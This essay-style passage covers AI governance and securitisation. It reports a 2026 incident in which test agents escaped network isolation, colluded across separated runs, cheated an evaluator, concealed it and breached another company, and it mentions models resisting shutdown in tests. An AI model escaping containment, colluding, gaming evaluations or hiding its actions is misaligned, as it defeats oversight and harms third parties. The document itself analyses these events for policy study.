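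The plan is weakest at the point where the leader is supposed to slow down. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project carried on. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience when he learned this. In the late 1950s American politicians demanded more missiles to close a supposed gap with the Soviet Union, but the United States turned out to be ahead. A government that had spent years telling its officials that survival depended on being first would need unusually good judgement to give up half its lead.

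Aschenbrenner also presented government control as inevitable, which made it seem pointless to debate whether it should happen. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that his business interests may have influenced his views. That is a reason to check his forecasts, though it doesn't show that any of them are wrong.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) put AI in the same category but recommended a very different policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had warned of a risk to all humanity in its one-sentence statement of 2023. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the national security commission. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company with a large American defence contract. The three wrote that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security" and that voluntary pauses by companies would not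 stop governments from competing.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they have the means. Spies could corrupt a training run, hackers could disable a data centre, and as a last resort missiles could destroy it. They argue that no state would make the attempt knowing this. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more open to outside scrutiny.

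The scheme also includes measures against terrorists, such as tracking advanced chips and protecting the files that contain trained models. Other measures, such as making chips domestically, are meant to keep a country competitive. Countries would therefore hold back on the most dangerous AI development but compete in almost every other area.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes MAIM from a race, because mutual threats would slow both sides down. It also argues that if companies made their data centres very hard to hack or sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and a crisis over a computing project could turn into a war. This is awkward because Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better protection against thieves and terrorists.

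Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing. A nuclear test shakes the ground, but a software improvement may leave no outward sign, so a nervous government might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The paper's historical examples of how people respond to that kind of pressure are not reassuring. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

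MAIM is nevertheless evidence against a simple version of Sears's argument. The case for it is based on national security, but its conclusion is that nobody should build superintelligence in a bid for dominance, which is close to what many campaigners want. A government could share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes and still decide that trying to win would be suicidal.

### New names for the safety institutes

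In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the time of the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse.

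The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name but did not adopt "security". In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet he told the center to focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks and to examine the AI systems of America's adversaries.

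The new names show which arguments the two governments expected to be popular, but they are poor evidence of a change in emergency powers. Neither institute gained the right to stop a company from releasing a model, and the British one continued to study how people might lose control of AI. Bias and discrimination clearly became a lower priority, so critics who had feared that catastrophic risk would draw attention away from present harms had some grounds for complaint.

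Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, ask whether governments mean the same thing by such words. They collected American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms appear near "safety", or near the Chinese *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The score for two terms x and y is ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] divided by −ln p(x,y), where p is the share of short passages that contain the given terms. The score is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

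| | Closest terms to "safety" | What the government is regulating, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | A product that needs a certificate before sale |
| United States | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | An engineered system whose risks each sector manages |
| China | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) | Infrastructure that the state must keep in order |

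They conclude that the three governments use the same terms to mean different things, and that agreeing on principles will therefore not produce compatible rules. Two officials could sign a declaration on "AI safety" while one is thinking about injuries to consumers and the other about social order.

The European result looks solid, but the American one rests on very little evidence. Guo and Zhang slide a window of 15 terms along the text, so a single mention of a word should fall into 15 overlapping windows. They count 15 windows containing "robustness" and 15 containing "reliability", so each word seems to appear only once in the American texts, close to "safety". One sentence is weak evidence for a national way of thinking. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

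They treat AI as successfully securitised in all three places, which the Copenhagen School would probably dispute. Certificates, sector rules and registration with a regulator are ordinary policy, even when the preamble is alarming. None of the terms they list as most central in the three sets of texts refers to humanity or extinction. The scientists' way of describing the danger had reached speeches and summit declarations by then, but it seems to have had little effect on the vocabulary of the rules.

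### When national security protects everyone

One objection to framing AI in national terms is that, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes, it turns a question with many reasonable answers, such as how strictly to regulate a company, into a choice between national survival and defeat. Companies have encouraged this framing. When the American government asked for advice on its AI plans in 2025, Amazon replied that open markets and technological dynamism served national security best. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people in all areas. Such a programme would give other governments a reason to start their own and to spend less time on precautions.

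Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the effect depends on which threat a government has in mind. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a disease may require developers to limit the biological information their models provide, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. It does this to protect its own citizens, but preventing an epidemic protects people in other countries too. Even measures against a rival can help. If American companies secure their models against theft by China, criminals and terrorists will also find them harder to steal.

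Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use biological weapons as their historical example. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme, largely because cheap biological weapons would have helped weaker adversaries more than a country that already had nuclear ones. Governments then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states might likewise act on AI out of national interest first and agree a treaty later, since it is easier to persuade one government to act than a hundred.

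This shows that self-interest can lead to a treaty, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The United States was giving up a weapon it barely needed. Advanced AI could bring wealth, scientific discoveries and military power, and the leading countries would lose the most by stopping. The convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. A similar treaty on AI would probably work best for things no government wants, such as AI that helps terrorists or escapes its owners, and worst for general capabilities, which every government wants.

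Whether national security gives leaders a reason for caution or for haste therefore depends largely on what they believe about loss of control. Leaders who believe that a runaway system would hurt the country that built it as much as its rivals have reason to be careful and to want others to be careful. They have reason to hurry if they think that only the other side would be careless enough to lose control.

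### Whether the security state will take over

Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, disputed the assumption that military and intelligence agencies would inevitably take charge of AI. He used "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School, for any shift of decisions from civilian and commercial hands to national security officials. Writing a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, he pointed out that the American government was hardly behaving as predicted. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he talked mostly about its civilian benefits and risks. China's leaders also seemed to treat their AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

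He thought there were good reasons for this. Atomic bombs had no customers, so governments had to pay for them, while AI companies could raise money from investors and earn it from users. Nationalising the companies would cost a great deal and might ruin an industry in which the United States was already ahead. Many of Trump's supporters in the technology business also wanted less government involvement.

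Several groups nonetheless gain from predicting a takeover. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, defence contractors could expect more orders, and safety advocates might find that Republicans who reject regulation will listen to national security arguments. Others then adjust their proposals to the future they expect, which helps bring it about. Leicht warned that secrecy would weaken outside experts and democratic oversight, and that it would be very hard to reverse once agencies had budgets and companies had contracts.

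His evidence dates from early 2025, and he admitted that an external shock could quickly change the picture. Private companies still ran the leading American projects in October 2026, which supports him on ownership. But a government can exert a great deal of control without ownership, through export rules, contracts and informal pressure. Despite their rivalry, Washington and Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026.

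### Who gets to speak for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that speaking for humanity is a harmless alternative to framing a threat as a matter of national security. They were responding to Sears's earlier proposal that governments make the survival of humankind the central aim of security policy. They credit him with bringing a proper theory of security to the study of extinction risks, but ask who would decide what humanity is and what its safety requires. In the past, people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation often excluded those they called savages. Speaking of a single "humanity" also hides the fact that some countries create far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it.

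Hobson and Corry also worry about risk-based framing. An emergency can end when a specific threat has passed, but a government that guards against risks will always have more conditions to watch. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, only worldwide surveillance and preventive policing might stop it. They fear that a small security elite would run such a system and that it would extend the power of countries that are already dominant. They also wonder whether national security is obsolete or whether people concerned about humanity only wish it were.

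Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells disagree with this approach. They favour risk-based framing because it leaves more room for ordinary politics and cooperation, though they too admit that it can make insecurity feel permanent. The disagreement is partly about scale. Requiring companies to report their tests is a mild precaution, but a worldwide duty to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model would need inspectors, informants and somebody with the power to punish violators.

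Baruch's plan illustrates the problem, although Hobson and Corry do not discuss it. He spoke in the name of the whole world, but his proposal would have let the United States keep its bombs during the transition while other countries opened their territory to inspection. Soviet diplomats could fairly say that what he presented as humanity's interest closely resembled America's. Their suspicion does not prove that the danger was invented or that control was a bad idea. Lilienthal's consultants had foreseen part of the objection and wanted to spread the authority's plants among different countries, so that no single power would gain a large advantage if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

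## The July 2026 agent attack and the UN scientific panel

Soviet diplomats distrusted Baruch's plan partly because the United States had written it. The UN General Assembly tried to avoid that problem in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel on AI whose members speak for no government and prescribe no policy. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Ten days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began an attack on the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the panel made the attack the subject of its next publication. (An agent is software that works through a task in many steps with little supervision.)

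### Forty experts and their rules

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel's stated model was the IPCC when the General Assembly confirmed its members in February, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he wanted "less hype, less fear".

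Unlike the IPCC, the panel doesn't need governments to approve its text, and no UN office reviews its findings, so it can publish a brief within weeks of an event. But the General Assembly limited it to non-military matters. It can study an agent that escapes from a company's test, but escapes from military tests are outside its mandate, as is much of the rivalry between states that worries national security writers.

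Ressa told reporters that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, The National reported. No member has to endorse every sentence. The consensus rule gives the findings some weight, because people from very different countries and specialities must broadly agree on them. It also encourages cautious wording without specific figures.

### The first report on catastrophe

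Most of the July report concerns jobs, health, children, languages and the gap between rich and poor countries. The panel also wrote that AI's capabilities were improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this mismatch "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It said this could happen if amateurs misused AI in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, or if people lost control of highly autonomous systems.

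For the second route, the panel relied on much the same kind of laboratory evidence as the International AI Safety Report, such as tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It added that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, which could speed up progress and make AI harder to control. The panel gave no probability for either route, and it acknowledged that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk from biological weapons.

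On the day of publication, Bengio put the point more starkly in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Engineers cannot guarantee that a chemical plant won't explode either, but they can estimate the chance from thousands of similar plants, and AI researchers have no such record. Bengio's statement is best read as a complaint about missing methods, and a minister can learn little from it about how large the danger is.

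Guterres, who is free to give advice, responded to the evidence dilemma the same day by telling governments not to wait. The panel came close to giving advice in one passage, where it wrote that AI agents were a change that "demands action" and that rules on liability and oversight should ensure that society does not build systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Read literally, that would rule out much current research.

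Two of the panel's less dramatic points became relevant sooner. The panel observed that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose which results officials see, so officials depend largely on the companies' goodwill to know whether the models are safe. It also warned that groups of agents might collude and that researchers had few ways to test for this.

### What the agents did

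Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, in an environment cut off from the internet.

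The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July the agents got around the network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had breached its infrastructure. On 21 July, OpenAI said it had traced the attack to its own tests and called it an unprecedented cyber incident (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). By mid-August, it was known that the agents had been collaborating before the attack, and members of Congress were demanding an urgent investigation (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert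 Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*).

OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on 26 August that gave the fullest account of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, whereas early press accounts said they were looking for the answers.

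Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from environments that were meant to be secure. On 18 September, Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, according to Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026). This long delay of four months means that the number of publicly known incidents depends heavily on how hard companies look for them and how soon they report them.

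### The brief of 21 September

The panel released its brief on the attack as heads of government gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief was an unedited advance version, presumably so it would be ready that week. The panel based the brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and earlier research, so it is an independent analysis of facts that came largely from the two companies.

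In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has a misaligned goal, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. These resemble the International AI Safety Report's propensity, capability and opportunity. In the summer's events, the agents' goal was to cheat on the test and hide it, and they were capable enough to break out and get into someone else's computers. The environment had weaknesses in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response.

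The attack falls somewhere between a laboratory experiment and the ordinary use of a product. Bengio stressed that it had happened "in a real system, not a laboratory", and the victim was real, but the agents were taking a hacking test with their usual refusals turned down.

The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control for a while during the July attack, since it was not constraining its agents. The attack does not meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because people stopped the agents. The panel said only that the risk factors had come together. Anyone who quotes it as having found a loss of control should say which definition they are using.

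The panel's most useful argument distinguishes incompetence from misalignment. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage at length. An AI system that gives wrong answers out of ignorance gets safer as it improves, but if a system consistently pursues a goal its users don't want, better planning makes it more effective at achieving that goal. The panel considers the Hugging Face attack a case of misalignment because hundreds of random mistakes were unlikely to produce a coordinated break-in and a cover-up.

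It infers from this that stopping one attack does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents, which may hide their activity better. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might occur, and it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. This is sound, because a single incident shows that something can happen but gives almost no information about how often it will.

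The release is less restrained than the analysis and includes the statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". News reports went further. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reported a call for action, although the UN panel made no recommendations and offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. The headline had some basis, because panel member Qinghua Lu said that people need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones.

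### "Collective security"

The panel also suggested that AI safety, besides being a matter for companies, "may be becoming a matter of collective security". Collective security traditionally means that states treat aggression against one of them as a concern for all, and the UN Charter lets the Security Council respond to such aggression with sanctions or force.

The panel's reasons were much milder. A failure in one company can spread across borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. These are reasons to share incident reports, as airlines do, and sharing them doesn't require emergency powers. In Kelle and Dando's terms, the panel argued for managing a risk, although the label suggests a threat.

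On the day of publication, Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* said that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue", although the panel had written only "may be becoming".

### Misaligned agents or careless engineers

Many security specialists saw the attack as an ordinary failure by the company. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, from the newsletter AI Central, quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that people were mistaking a badly designed reward for autonomy, and that the system was doing a task OpenAI had set, with tools OpenAI had given it.

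The panel accepts much of this. In its release, it calls neglected basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", and treats the way agents are trained as the more serious underlying concern. It also explains misalignment partly through reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. Khlaaf's account of a faulty reward and the panel's account of a misaligned goal could describe the same agents.

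The agents got out because they were badly isolated, a known kind of mistake with known remedies, but that doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so the break-in alone is weak evidence that they had a goal of their own. Cheating the evaluator and covering their tracks, which OpenAI had not asked them to do, are better evidence for the panel's view.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, try to combine the two readings in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that companies and governments will need to invest in better methods for more capable agents. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want money for research, for turning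 research into usable tools, and for changing organisations so that engineers use those tools.

The last item matters most. OpenAI had money, expertise and strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into another company, yet it failed to use existing precautions. If that is what happened, attributing the attack to bad security is not very reassuring, because the same people will be containing the next models. But the diagnosis does change the remedy. A government that blames careless engineering can order inspections now, but if it blames training methods, it has to wait for researchers to find better ones.

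### The responses

The attack ended ten weeks before the panel's brief appeared, and several people had acted by then.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | The UN panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
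| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower progress |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |
| 23 September | Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei brief the Security Council |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission probe |
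| 23 November | Guterres asks for an international framework within a year |

OpenAI's first pause covered training meant to prepare its newest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In a broader second pause, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

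News agencies disagreed about why OpenAI had paused training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent in training that got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Neither report attributes the pause to the UN brief, and the first pause came a month before the brief.

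OpenAI's two pauses were public, but they fell well short of what the 2023 pause letter had asked for. OpenAI alone chose when they began, what they covered and when they would end, and it started releasing its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, between them. Outsiders had no established way to check compliance. David Krueger, founder of the campaign group Evitable, had already refused to praise OpenAI for its openness in July, saying he would celebrate when it stopped putting his life at risk.

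In his essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to the first of these, and Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Eleven days later both men addressed the UN Security Council, which the Associated Press covered under the headline *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). De Wilde thought private actors had to start by seeking public attention. The Council is a much higher-level audience, though its members can listen to a briefing without voting on anything.

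The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an official told Reuters for *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. That disclosure therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

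The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It resembles the voluntary testing plan from Bletchley Park, except that the president of the companies' home country put his name to it.

AI Central, a sceptical and rather polemical source, complains that the companies whose engineering caused the problem wrote most of the remedies. It argues that only large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators, which is a reasonable worry. It also argues that these measures do nothing about weak test environments, but this is overstated, because an auditor could inspect a test environment. Whether the accord's auditors will do so depends on terms that the companies can still influence.

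### The president's refusal

The warnings from company heads did not persuade Trump to slow AI down. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

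In the first remark, Trump gives a reason of sorts, that a capable leader's judgement can replace rules. His administration had given a more conventional reason in January 2025, when his executive order made it American policy to sustain global dominance in AI for the sake of prosperity, competitiveness and national security. On that view, a slowdown is dangerous because it weakens the nation.

This is the pattern Sears described, in which a leader hears two competing accounts of the danger. Unusually, the people asking for restraint included the heads of the companies that stood to profit, as well as scientists, who had asked for it in 1946. Trump could fairly answer that nothing stopped the companies from slowing down on their own. They could reply, as the Future of Life Institute did for them in 2023, that a company that stops alone falls behind. Trump's appeal to his own judgement is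 weaker, because a president can only judge what he knows about, and OpenAI itself took until 20 July to trace the attack to its own agents.

Despite the refusal, Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House had adopted a framework for evaluating the most capable models and decided not to publish it. Scholars of the Paris School would pay more attention to this framework than to the speeches, because an unpublished evaluation scheme can shape what companies may do without any leader declaring an emergency, and the public cannot read its terms to dispute them.

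### Securitisation, politicisation or self-restraint

The panel and the company heads differ when judged by the five questions. The panel's members speak as experts, describe human control of AI as the thing at risk, request no particular measure and set no deadline. By the Copenhagen School's standard that isn't a securitising move, although the phrase "collective security" may suggest one. Amodei and Altman came much closer, because they spoke of a danger to everyone and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down soon.

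Their most important audience was the American government, which has authority over their companies, and it declined. No government suspended a normal rule or ordered a halt. The securitising move had therefore failed, at least as of the end of September, despite the Security Council's attention.

Politicisation is easier to find. AI Central reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two AI bills in the second week of September, which created the first state framework for independent audits, and that senators were drafting a bill to impose a duty of care on developers. OpenAI dropped its opposition to four Californian bills the same week. All of this is ordinary legislative politics. Trombetta, who counts any policy that would not otherwise have come about as a success, might count these measures, but some of the bills were already before the legislature, and it is hard to say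 what the attack added.

The most drastic measure of the period was OpenAI's voluntary, temporary halt to work on its best models, which no government had been willing to order. In a way, the halt meets Floyd's test, since the company changed its behaviour and gave the danger as its reason. Floyd also asks who benefits. OpenAI had just hacked another organisation, and its agents had probed government websites, so it had legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. The pause is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was acting for humanity.

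By November, diplomats had regained the initiative. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres cited recent cyberattacks and developers' own warnings of existential risk. He asked member states to agree a framework for managing AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", as The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. He described work on comparable safety assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). All of this is normal politics, and he did not assume that one model would suit every country. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's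 *Preliminary Report*. Governments would then have about six months to use it before Guterres's deadline.

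## Marches, walkouts and the demand for a treaty, 2025–2026

On 14 November 2026, nine days before Guterres asked for an international framework, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to call on Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Theirs was one of several campaigns that took warnings about AI to the public in 2025 and 2026. The campaigners broadly agree that a few companies are moving too fast towards machines nobody could control, but they disagree about who should stop the companies. Different campaigns have appealed to the companies themselves, Congress, the British government and the two presidents.

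### A statement, a book and a draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The statement does not specify who should impose the ban it calls for, so signatories may disagree on whether it should come through an act of Congress or a UN treaty. More people have signed the statement than have joined any of the marches, though signing takes less effort than marching.

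A month earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals, so the system may pursue goals the engineers did not intend, like the agent that ran to the coin's old position. In their view, a system far more capable than people would then get its way, much as a strong chess program beats an amateur with moves the amateur can't foresee. The first serious failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the mistake.

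The first step is the most open to challenge. The coin experiment shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that it nearly always will, and engineers can practise on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such practice reveals little about a system strong enough to overpower its makers. The worry is reasonable, but it supports great uncertainty better than the near-certainty in the title.

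If a developer anywhere could kill everyone, one country's ban would not be enough. In May 2026 MIRI published a draft international agreement inspired by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Under that treaty, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while five that already had them kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The precedent is encouraging because only a few more countries have built nuclear weapons since. But unlike the 1968 treaty, a ban on superintelligence would demand the most from the countries closest to building it, the United States and China.

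### From company offices to governments

PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, until effective regulation is in place. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). They asked the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, which the companies could have done without any immediate loss. Each company says it can't stop alone, but a government might find it easier to impose a pause if all of them had said they would accept one.

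In late July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, company staff published their own open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for "time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Employees of every major AI laboratory signed, according to Wakefield's *Frontier Panic* (2026), and so did Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Mark Chen, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Amodei and Sutskever, as heads of their companies, could also slow work there themselves. Few people at the leading companies had signed the 2023 pause letter.

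By mid-September, Amodei had called for slower progress and Altman had agreed. The February marchers had wanted a pause, so this met part of their demand, though only in words. Nothing connects the two men's statements to the march.

Meanwhile, the campaigners had begun to address governments. On 21 November hundreds of people marched with PauseAI's British branch from the BBC to Downing Street. The movement Stop the AI Race also began to address governments. In July protesters carrying its banner had gone from OpenAI's office to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) recorded in *Photos* for the local news site Mission Local. In November its supporters met outside OpenAI again, but they directed their message to Trump and Xi, who were due to meet five days later.

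In an AFP report carried in Greek by zougla.gr (2026), Zack Davis, a former software engineer at the November protest, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Clémence Peyrot, director of the French group Pause IA, told the agency that people could not trust companies to guarantee their safety.

The argument is coherent, and company executives have used its first half for years. But everyone below the two presidents can use it as an excuse to wait, with companies citing their competitors and legislatures citing Beijing. The campaign then depends on two leaders, one of whom had already said he would not slow down.

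| Date in 2026 | Place | Whom the protesters addressed | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | Heads of AI companies | More than 300 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Hundreds |
| 17 September | San Francisco, at the Dreamforce technology conference | The technology industry | About two dozen |
| 20 October | San Francisco, as part of a national walkout | Congress | About two dozen |
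| 14 November | San Francisco | Trump and Xi | About 150 |
| 14 November | Paris | Trump and Xi | About 100, by the organiser's count |
| 21 November | London | The British government | Hundreds |

The September figure comes from Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Journalists reported all the figures, but the Paris one is Peyrot's own. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so it is impossible to tell whether the London protests grew between February and November. The two smallest San Francisco protests were on weekdays and the two larger ones were on Saturdays, which may explain much of the difference in size.

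The July march took place on the day OpenAI's agents began their attack, before anybody outside the company knew about it. De Wilde thought a disaster could change the political mood in days, and the attack did lead to bills, statements and pauses. Yet the San Francisco protest four months later was apparently smaller than the one before the news broke. This is weak evidence about the public mood, because Stop the AI Race had organised rallies in about twenty cities that day in November, including New York, Washington, Montreal and Berlin.

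### Whose warnings the campaigners quote

Marchers often say that experts are warning of extinction. One London marcher, a 33-year-old who gave his name as Chris, told the Anadolu news agency that many knowledgeable people thought AI could pass human level and reach "strong superintelligence" within one or two years. He admitted it sounded like science fiction. Yeni Şafak, which carried the interviews, mentioned the UN panel's criticism of existing safeguards as background, but the marchers it quoted spoke about experts in general.

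The best-known number in these campaigns comes from one person, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods. On 8 September he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning. PauseAI's volunteers quickly organised an emergency protest at Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described the protest in its headline as taking "Scientists' Warning" to the government.

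Hubinger's willingness to say this about his own industry suggests that he is sincere, but his figure is a personal judgement with no published method to check. Campaigners can still put it on a placard, which is hard to do with the cautiously worded findings of the International AI Safety Report.

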